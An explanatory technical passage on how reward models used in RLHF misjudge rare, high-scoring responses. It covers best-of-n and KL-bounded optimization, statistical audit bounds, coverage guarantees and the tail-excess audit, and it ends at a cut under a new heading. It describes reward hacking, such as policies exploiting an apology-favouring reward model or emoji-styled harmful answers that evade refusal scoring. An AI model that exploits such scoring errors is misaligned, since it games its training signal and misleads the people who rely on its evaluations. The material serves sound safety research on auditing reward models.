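# Estimating how often and how badly reward models err on rare inputs

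## Reward models, their errors and why rare errors matter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly a person would rate the response. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that needs far more ratings than people can supply. Developers train the network to imitate people's judgments of a sample of responses, then use it to score all the others.

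Some of those scores are wrong. A high score for a bad response that the language model rarely writes causes trouble out of proportion to its frequency. Such errors have little effect on an average taken over typical responses, but training makes the language model more likely to write responses that score high, so a bad response that used to appear once in a thousand attempts can become the usual answer.

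### From comparisons to scores

Labelers normally compare responses instead of scoring them directly. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Training then adjusts the network so that its scores make the recorded choices likely.

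The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in full. If response A scores r(A) and response B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice the labeler actually made.

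Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the network predicts that a labeler will pick A 73% of the time. If the labeler does pick A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is nearly three times as strong. A pair that the network already orders correctly by a margin of 4 has a loss of only 0.02, and training on it barely changes the network.

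The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and engineers set it by convention. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The unit does have a meaning, because a score difference is the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. If labelers like two responses equally but the model scores one of them 3 too high, it predicts that they will prefer that one 95% of the time. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so if no labeler ever compared a certain kind of response with anything, its score is an extrapolation that training never checks.

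InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the apparent error is disagreement among people. That disagreement makes a small real defect hard to detect.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy is the model before optimization against the reward model, and the optimized policy is the distribution of responses that results from it.

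Best-of-n is the simpler method, and it changes no weights. The reference policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it with n set to 4, 16 or 64 on a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. When the answers came from reinforcement learning against a reward model instead, judges preferred them 58% of the time.

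Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the network so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so engineers usually subtract a penalty and maximize

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

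The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far optimization has moved the policy. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability after optimization and its probability before, taken over responses sampled from the optimized policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.2 nats for n = 64.

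The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/β). A low reference probability therefore protects against a bad response only until the score outweighs it, and a small score advantage can be enough. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with β at 0.05. At that setting, a response that is a million times less probable than its rival under the reference policy becomes equally probable under the optimal policy if its score is 0.69 higher. In log-odds, 0.69 is a two-to-one preference. Real training runs stop well short of the exact optimum, but they push the policy toward it.

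### Tail errors

The true reward is the quality that the score ought to track. Nobody can observe it directly, so in practice it comes from careful labels, an exact checker such as a test suite for code, or a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Such a stand-in, called a gold reward model, makes the true reward easy to measure but leaves out all the errors that real labelers make.

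A reward model's error on a response is the difference between its score and the true reward, once the two share a zero point and a unit. A tail error is a response that is rare under the reference policy and that the reward model scores far above its true reward. The error magnitude is the size of that overestimate, and the error frequency is the probability of sampling a tail error. The frequency is defined only for a given distribution of responses. The same defect can have a frequency of one in a thousand under the reference policy and one in two under the optimized policy.

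*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a typical case. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy began to apologize persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed.

Errors need not be rare or strange to cost something. Gao and colleagues work through the mildest case, in which the score equals the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. Picking the highest score then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is an illusion. The other half is real, though, and true quality keeps rising however hard one selects. Their experiments showed it rising and then falling, the pattern called overoptimization, so something else had to be at work. They put most of the fall down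 to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the network may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. (Noise with heavier tails than a bell curve can also produce a fall.)

### Rare, high-scoring, or both

In this literature, "tail" can mean either responses that the reference policy rarely produces or responses at the top of the score range. Many responses belong to only one of these groups. Random strings of characters are extremely rare, but if they score badly, optimization will not make them more likely. On an easy factual question, nearly every sampled response may be correct and score close to the maximum, so high scores are common and accurate.

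*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason to worry less about errors, but only in one of these tails. The paper studies policy-gradient training, which includes PPO, in a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients. Wrong scores below the policy's initial average generally did little harm, because training makes responses with such scores less likely anyway. Wrong scores on very improbable responses also made almost no difference, because a response influences an update in proportion to its probability.

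A response's low probability keeps a wrong score from mattering only temporarily. In the theorem of Shang and colleagues, the total probability of responses that can be wrongly scored without mattering shrinks exponentially with training time. In their equations, a response also gains probability when similar responses score well, even if it hardly ever appears itself. For example, a particular grovelling paragraph may have a negligible chance of appearing, but mild apologies are common, and if those score well, the extreme versions become more likely too.

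There is no such protection at the top of the score range. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how true quality changes when a reward model misorders different parts of the range, with both true reward and score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the KL-penalized optimum, each part of the range counts in proportion to e^(score/β), so at β = 0.05 responses at the very top count about 22,000 times as much as those in the middle. A reward model that reversed the order of the best responses gave acceptable results under light optimization but much worse ones as optimization increased. One that ordered only the top 10% correctly and scrambled the rest soon came close to the best achievable result. The calculation assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores. This excludes the apology case, where some bad responses score far above other bad ones, so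 if anything the calculation understates the problem.

Optimizing for the reward model's score therefore leads towards responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because the highest scores tend to be among them. Labelers have also supplied the fewest comparisons for these responses.

### How an average hides the problem

Best-of-n with n = 64 draws 64 responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Each draw has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% of the policy's possible responses by score, so the chance that at least one of the 64 is in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. Whenever that happens, the response kept is also from the top 1%.

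| n | KL divergence (nats) | Winners from the top 1% of scores | Winners from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Now suppose that every response in the top 1% of scores is bad and the reward model is perfect everywhere else. A random pair of responses includes at least one from that top 1% about 2% of the time, so the model's accuracy at picking the better response can drop by at most two percentage points. Someone comparing reward models would consider that gap unimportant, yet best-of-64 would return a bad response 47% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores stays practically invisible in best-of-n until n reaches about 1/δ.

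Benchmarks for reward models do not sample from the policy that someone is about to optimize. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, and measures how often a reward model scores the correct response highest. The responses come from 20 models, along with some written by people. The benchmark may therefore miss errors that a reward model makes only on one policy's rare outputs.

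Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *R-Align* that two reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of very different quality. They compared two generative reward models, which write a justification before giving a verdict. The two models scored 74.1 and 74.7 on one benchmark, 87.9 and 88.5 on a second, and 65.2 and 65.1 on a third. They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving in one run, while its measured quality collapsed in the other. The reward model in the run that collapsed had far more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as praising bullet points when the response's real merit was sympathy. Because this is a single comparison, it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports, from a larger training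 effort, that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily give a better trained model, and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward mere length while a 72-billion-parameter one did not.

Average scores are still useful. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of best-of-16 responses. The link was much weaker for PPO. Very low scores gave some warning, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 trained similarly good policies, and some top scorers did badly when they came from a different model family than the policy. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model and found that the highest-scoring responses were worse than average in only six, all in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their own measure of the tail at predicting where a smaller n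 would help. But they had only 32 responses per prompt, so by their own rule both measures would have missed a defect much narrower than the top 3%. Averages seem to identify reward models that rank badly in general but miss narrow defects in otherwise good ones.

### The question for an audit

An audit compares a reward model's scores on a finite set of responses with more trustworthy labels. Its results describe the distribution that the responses came from, usually the reference policy. Optimization then produces a different distribution, which depends partly on the reward model's errors. In an audit of 1,000 responses, about ten come from the top 1% of scores and about one from the top 0.1%, but best-of-1,000 sampling takes most of its winners from that top 0.1%.

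Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons does not solve this problem. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones of the same kind, from overoptimization, where the policy's scores improve even on a validation set while user satisfaction falls. Held-out comparisons are the same kind of data as the training comparisons, so they expose only overfitting. An audit needs coverage, meaning that the distribution it samples from gives enough probability to the responses the optimized policy will produce. The question is therefore whether a finite audit can bound both the frequency and the magnitude of the errors a strong optimizer would reach, given that the audit samples from one distribution and the optimizer moves to another.

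Researchers study rare reward-model errors in several ways. Some label random samples or have people re-judge held-out responses, while others search for bad responses with high scores. Some use importance sampling, which draws rare responses more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Others train ensembles of reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning of possible error. Researchers also try to extrapolate from the largest observed errors to larger ones, and to compute certificates, which are upper bounds on error that hold with a stated probability. The remaining evidence comes from training runs and released systems, usually after the errors have occurred.

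## What a random sample can guarantee about an optimized policy

The simplest audit is to draw responses at random from the reference policy and have careful labelers check each one for tail errors. Suppose they check m responses and find none. If the error frequency is p, each response is free of tail errors with probability 1 − p, so all m are with probability (1 − p)^m. That probability falls to 5% when m log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the cutoff is p ≈ 3/m. Any higher frequency would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such audits.

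Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial develops liver damage, the result is still consistent with a true rate of one case in 500.

If auditors find no errors in 3,000 responses, the error frequency is therefore at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single error would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The rule requires independent draws from one distribution, correct labels and a definition of error chosen before the audit, but no assumptions about the reward model. The 0.1% bound applies only to the reference policy. A bound for the optimized policy also requires a limit on how much optimization can multiply the error frequency.

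### The limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a tail error only if at least one of its n draws is a tail error, so its error frequency is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, or roughly np when p is small. After the clean audit of 3,000, best-of-64 returns a tail error at most 6.2% of the time and best-of-1,000 at most 63%. The bound still holds if p is an average over prompts with very different error frequencies. Concentrating the errors on a few prompts only lowers the overall error frequency after selection, because no prompt can fail more than 100% of the time.

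Selection reaches this limit when every tail error outscores every other response. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each response under best-of-n, assuming no ties. It is F^n − (F − π)^n, where π is the response's probability under the reference policy and F is the chance that a random draw from that policy scores no higher than the response. If errors make up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses and occupy the top of the score range, best-of-64 raises their frequency to 6.2%. If they sit just above the 99th percentile, their frequency rises to 3.5%, and if they sit just above the 90th, it falls to 0.009%.

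An auditor who doesn't know how the reward model scores its errors has to assume they score highest. Keeping the bound on error frequency under best-of-n below 5% then takes about 58 clean labels for each unit of n, or about 3,700 for best-of-64 and 58,000 for best-of-1,000. With only n clean labels, the bound rises to 95%.

Labeling only the winners takes far fewer labels. An auditor who runs best-of-64 on 3,000 random prompts and finds every winner clean has bounded the error frequency of best-of-64 itself at 0.1%. That takes 192,000 generated responses but only 3,000 labels. The bound holds only for that n, that reward model and that language model. With reinforcement learning, the auditor can't do the equivalent audit until training ends, and any further training puts it out of date.

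### The limit for a given KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has no n, but engineers can estimate d, the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. Let q be the error frequency under the optimized policy. Sorting responses into errors and non-errors discards information, and discarding information can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between the two sorted distributions is therefore at most d:

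q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ d.

The left side is at least q log(1/p) − log 2, which gives

q ≤ (d + log 2) / log(1/p).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove this in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, in a form where p, q and d are averages over many pairs of distributions. For a language model, these are averages over prompts.

With p at 0.001 and d at 3 nats, q is at most 3.69/6.91, or 53%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives the same figure to the nearest percent, so the simplification barely loosens the bound. A policy can reach the exact limit by raising the probability of every tail error by one common factor and lowering the probability of everything else by another.

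At 10 nats the formula gives 1.55, which is above 1 and so rules nothing out. This is because an optimizer could drop every response except the tail errors and keep their relative probabilities. Each remaining response would become 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence would be exactly log(1/p), or 6.9 nats for p = 0.001. With 10 nats, an optimizer could make an event certain even if its original probability was e^−10, about one in 22,000.

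Pushing the bound on p down to e^−10 takes about 66,000 clean labels, which at 10 nats would rule out little more than a policy that errs every time. Guaranteeing an error frequency below one half at that distance would take nearly six billion clean labels, and guaranteeing one below 10% would take about 10^45. A distance of 10 nats is not extreme, because the divergence adds up over a whole response. A policy that shifts by an average of 0.02 nats at each of 500 tokens (the word fragments it writes one at a time) has moved that far.

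The table gives the upper bounds, at 95% confidence, for clean audits of four sizes.

| Clean labels | Reference policy | Best-of-64 | Best-of-1,000 | Any policy at 3 nats | Any policy at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 47% | over 99.9% | 80% | no bound |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6.2% | 63% | 53% | no bound |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 40% | no bound |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |

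Collecting ten times as many labels eventually lowers the bound for best-of-n by a factor of ten, but it only adds 2.3 to the denominator of the bound for an arbitrary policy at a fixed KL divergence.

Even at the same KL divergence, the two kinds of optimizer differ in how much more likely they can make a rare response. Beirami and colleagues prove that the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is only an upper limit. With two equally likely responses to choose from, the true divergence never passes 0.69 nats, however large n is. For best-of-64, the formula gives a limit of 3.2 nats, and no response becomes more than 64 times as likely as before. Another policy with a divergence of 3.2 nats can make one rare kind of response more than 500 times as likely while keeping the relative probabilities of most others nearly unchanged. An auditor with 3,000 clean labels who knew only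 the 3.2-nat limit could therefore bound the error frequency of best-of-64 at 56%, while counting draws gives a bound of 6.2%.

### True reward along the score range

The bounds so far count errors. To see what happens to quality, it helps to replace each score with its quantile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u. A random response has a quantile spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1), and the average true reward of best-of-n is

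V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this representation. Gui and colleagues later used it to audit top-scoring responses and to study which kinds of noise make quality fall.

Suppose true reward equals u up to the 99th percentile and is zero above it. The integral is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1). A single random response has an expected true reward of 0.49, compared with 0.50 without the defect. Expected true reward rises to 0.81 at n = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.51 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256.

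Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) changes direction no more often than Q does. To guarantee that V(n) changes direction at most once, an auditor would therefore have to establish separately that true reward does so at most once along the score range. Khalaf and colleagues state that V(n) changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. Suppose responses are correct when they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy then rises from 40% for a single response to 61% at n = 3, falls to 6% at n = 64 and rises again to 63% at n = 1,000.

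The identity also shows how hard a narrow defect can be to detect. If true reward runs from 0 to 1 and two possible curves Q differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n values differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is at most nδ. This is the same best-of-n limit as before, with δ in place of p. A defect in the top ten-thousandth of scores can therefore change the value of best-of-100 by at most 0.01, but it can change the value of best-of-10,000 by as much as 0.63.

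Researchers estimate V(n) from a pool of K labeled responses per prompt. Averaging over all the ways to choose n responses from the pool gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to K. At n = K, the estimate uses only the label of the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

Gui and colleagues prove that no such pool can certify that quality keeps rising beyond n = K. For any pool size and any tolerance, there is a second quality curve that matches the rising one within that tolerance up to K but later returns to the quality of a random response. Labeling more prompts narrows the tolerance but never removes it. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve past the size of the pool. Evidence against such a collapse has to come from outside the pool, such as from knowledge of how the reward model makes its mistakes, though the theorem doesn't make a collapse likely.

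### When a low average error guarantees a good policy

Developers seldom count a reward model's errors on rare inputs. More often they measure its average error on data like its training data and hope that a low average means a good policy. In a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) work out when this hope is justified.

Average error here is the mean absolute difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, as a share of the true reward's range. Regret measures how good the policy is, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A training distribution counts as safe, for a given error ε and regret limit L, if every reward model with average error up to ε leads to a policy with regret below L. This standard is demanding because a single reward model within the error limit makes the distribution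 unsafe if it leads to a policy with regret of L or more.

The first result is that a training distribution is safe for any small enough ε if it gives every possible response some probability. A reward model with almost no average error can then be only slightly wrong on any response, so the policy it scores highest must also be the best under the true reward.

But "small enough" depends on the least likely response. The guarantee requires ε to be smaller than L times that response's probability, times a factor that depends on the task, and Fluri and colleagues show that this condition is tight to within a factor of √2. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−30, and most text is less predictable than that, so the guarantee requires an average error too small to measure.

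If developers fix ε in advance instead, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and all the responses it gives have a combined probability below ε in the training data. A reward model could score those responses just above the best legitimate ones and be perfect elsewhere. Its average error would stay within ε, since it errs on less than a fraction ε of the data and by little more than the full range, but the bad policy would be optimal for it.

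Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary English, all scored correctly, but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could rate the emoji answers highly with no visible effect on its average error. Adding emoji answers to the data fixes that case, but there are many other styles. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no responses in common, every training distribution is unsafe. With ε at 1%, a hundred such styles are enough, because the training probabilities add up to one, so at least one style must get 1% or less of the total.

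### What regularization changes

Those results assume that the optimizer maximizes only the score. If training also penalizes moving away from the reference policy, a weaker version of the positive result holds. For small enough ε, the trained policy is better than the reference policy, provided the penalty leaves any room for improvement under the true reward. This guarantee is useful, but it is modest if the reference policy is poor.

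The negative result also still holds. The distribution is again unsafe once the bad responses are rare enough, but they now have to be rarer than before, by a factor that depends on the penalty and the task. Fluri and colleagues prove a separate version for RLHF trained on comparisons with a KL penalty. It requires only that, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

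Even with a KL penalty, a small average error doesn't guarantee a good optimized policy. Take the KL-penalized optimum with β at 0.05, and suppose every response scores 0 except one bad response with a reference probability of one in a million. That response will make up 90% of the optimized policy's output if the reward model scores it just 0.80 too high, which adds less than a millionth to the average error. If the response is a million times rarer still, the required overestimate rises to 1.49, but its contribution to the average error shrinks about 500,000-fold. This is because the required overestimate grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity, while the response's weight in the average falls in direct proportion to its rarity.

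In the first case the policy ends up about 12 nats from the reference policy, and in the second about 25. The penalty discourages movement but doesn't cap it, so an auditor can't work out which value of d to use in the KL bound from the coefficient β alone, and has to estimate d from the trained policy.

Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current techniques aren't mature enough for high-stakes use. The proofs show that a reward model with a fatal flaw can have a low average error, but they don't establish how often training produces one. Neural networks usually do better than worst-case theory predicts, and real optimizers stop short of the optimum. Shang and colleagues also found that a response the policy almost never samples has little influence on training. These are reasons to expect fewer disasters than the theorems allow, but a guarantee requires an extra assumption.

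### Guarantees that assume coverage

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the reference policy covers the responses that matter. They measure how well it covers a given policy with a coefficient C, which is the ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own responses. A high C means poor coverage. C is 1 if the two policies are identical, and 100 if the policy always gives one answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time.

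Let ε² now stand for the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy. The model's average error under any other policy is then at most √(C ε²), where C is that policy's coefficient. For best-of-n, C is at most n, because selection makes no response more than n times as likely, so the average error is at most √(n ε²).

Huang and colleagues use this to bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy with coefficient C. If true reward runs from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most a constant times

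C log(1/ε)/n + √(n ε²),

once n is large enough for the theorem to apply. The first term shrinks with n, because more draws make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second grows, because more draws also give the reward model's errors more chances to win. With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, and leaving the constant out, the sum is lowest at about 0.31, near n = 440. By n = 10,000 the second term alone equals the whole range of the true reward. The growth isn't a weakness of the proof, since they construct cases in which best-of-n really does lose that much, up to logarithmic factors.

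Every method needs some coverage. For any algorithm that picks a response, however many samples it draws, there are cases where it falls short of the comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(C ε²). Best-of-n can come close to that limit if n is chosen well and no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. If only the average ratio of those probabilities is small, best-of-n can do considerably worse.

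Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the limit up to a constant. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the square of the probability ratio, so a response's probability grows in proportion to its score above a threshold instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.05, a response is at most about 21 times as likely under the target distribution as under the original policy. With a KL penalty and the same coefficient, it can be 485 million times as likely. The cap of 21 makes a random audit far more useful, because 3,000 clean labels would bound the optimized policy's error frequency at about 2%. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while under the new algorithm it leveled off.

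All these guarantees assume ε² and C are known, but an audit can only partly establish either. Even after 3,000 clean labels, one response in a thousand could still be wrong by the full range, which would add 0.001 to the mean squared error. For best-of-64, these undetected errors alone could add up to √(64 × 0.001), or 0.25, to the bound on average error. Counting draws gives a much tighter figure of 0.062 from the same audit. Both figures assume that no error exceeds the full range, but ordinary reward-model scores have no ceiling unless engineers impose one.

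The coefficient C is harder to estimate. For a finished policy, engineers can compute the probability ratio on sampled responses, but a few enormous ratios can dominate the average. If the policy gives a particular response one time in a thousand, and training made that response a million times more likely, it alone adds 1,000 to C. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing it. Before training, there is no final policy to sample from. For the good comparison policy, C depends on which responses are truly best, which the reward model is supposed to identify. Fluri and colleagues derive an exact test of whether a training distribution is safe for optimization without a penalty, but running it also requires the true reward.

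The theorems of Huang and colleagues apply to each prompt separately, with that prompt's own ε² and C, but an audit usually spreads its labels over many prompts. Finding no tail errors in one response to each of 3,000 prompts is good evidence about the average prompt but almost none about any particular one. If half the responses to a prompt were tail errors, checking a single response would miss the problem half the time.

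## Human relabeling of held-out responses

In an audit by relabeling, people judge responses that were not used to train the reward model. With a fixed budget, an auditor can label random responses from the reference policy, the responses that the reward model scores highest, or the outputs of a policy already optimized against the reward model. The choice matters even if the labels reveal no reward model errors.

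If human raters label 300 randomly drawn responses and find no reward model errors, the rule of three bounds the error frequency at 1% with 95% confidence. If the 300 are instead drawn at random from the top 1% of scores and again contain no errors, the same bound applies within that band. Because the band holds only 1% of all responses, errors in it make up at most 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's output. Reaching that figure with random responses would take about 30,000 error-free labels. The auditor still has to generate and score at least 30,000 responses to find 300 in the top 1%, but that takes no human time.

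| Where the 300 clean labels go | Error bound for best-of-64 | Error bound for best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 47% | over 99.9% |
| Top 1% of scores | 53% | 9.5% |
| Winners of best-of-64 | 1% | 15% |

The audit of the top 1% gives a loose bound for best-of-64 because 53% of the winners score below the 99th percentile, which the audit doesn't cover. Best-of-1,000 almost never picks a winner from that range. Labeling the winners of best-of-64 gives the tightest bound for that n and also limits the error rate for larger n. For example, the best of 1,000 responses is roughly the best of 16 such winners, so its error rate is at most about 16 times theirs.

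Adding a second band fixes the bound for best-of-64. About 370 clean labels in the top 1% of scores and another 370 in the next 9% bound its winners' error frequency at 3.7%, with 95% confidence overall. The bottom 90% needs no labels because only one winner in 850 comes from it. Random sampling would need about 5,000 labels to reach the same bound. Dividing a population into bands and sampling each separately, as done here with bands of reward model scores, is called stratified sampling.

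Such a table isn't possible for reinforcement learning, because nobody knows in advance which scores the trained policy will favor, or which responses within a score band. A direct bound requires labeling the trained policy's outputs.

### Ranking within a prompt

The "top 1% of scores" has to mean the top 1% for each prompt, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. If an auditor pools all prompts and takes the highest scores, responses to easy prompts fill the top 1%. One way to sample the top 1% for each prompt is to generate 1,000 responses to each of 300 prompts, then label one response per prompt, chosen at random from the ten that score highest.

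The same distinction explains why a reward model can agree well with people overall and still choose badly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model prompted to grade in this way is called an LLM judge, and developers use it much as they use a reward model. Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores that stood in for true quality. But picking the response with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given. The judge found the best of the four responses 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

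Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When all four responses to a prompt were poor, both sets of scores were low, which raised the correlation but did not help choose among the responses. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, and it contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47 because so little of the variance was within prompts.

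The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied two-thirds of the time. In a separate test with only two candidates, asking it to compare them directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Some easy pairs inflated these figures, and direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for compute.

Obviously bad responses in a test set make the problem harder to see. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at separating the good responses. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified answer over several flawed ones than over just one. Part of that drop occurs because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more candidates.

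Better judges have a smaller gap between overall and within-prompt correlation. All five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 prompts had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, but the best, GPT-5.2, reached 0.70 within prompts and captured 69% of the possible improvement. Most of the evidence comes from candidates written by different models or under different instructions. In a test with four fresh responses from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the captured improvement was only 2%, though that test had just 24 prompts.

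### The tail-excess audit

Gui and colleagues built an audit that looks only at the top of each prompt's ranking. Their statistic, the tail excess, is the average true reward of the highest-scoring responses to a prompt minus the average true reward of all responses to that prompt, averaged over prompts. With 32 responses per prompt they used the top four:

tail excess = average over prompts of (accuracy of the top 4 − accuracy of all 32).

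A negative value means high-scoring responses are worse than random ones. The statistic depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change it.

The data came from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It covers mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following, with about 500 prompts each. Four language models wrote the responses, and automatic checks such as unit tests determined which were correct, so the audit needed no human labelers. It covered 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for 65 combinations of model and task.

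Gui and colleagues split the prompts into a calibration half and a held-out half to avoid using the same responses both to find a defect and to confirm it. They computed the tail excess on the calibration half. If it was negative, they capped n at the value up to 32 that gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise, they left n at 32. They then measured how much accuracy the cap gained over best-of-32 on the held-out half, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

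The table shows the six code-generation failures, the only combinations with a negative tail excess.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
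| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of the six combinations, the best n was 1, so any use of the reward model made the programs worse. On held-out prompts, the cap gained an average of 9.2 percentage points in these six combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. A softer rule, which picks from all 32 responses but is more likely to pick higher-ranked ones, gained almost as much.

The top-ranked incorrect programs looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors and to document what the function does. The failures also depended on which language model had written the responses. Eurus-7B's top-ranked programs were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku had. An audit on one language model's responses can therefore misestimate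 a reward model's accuracy on another's.

### What the near tie means

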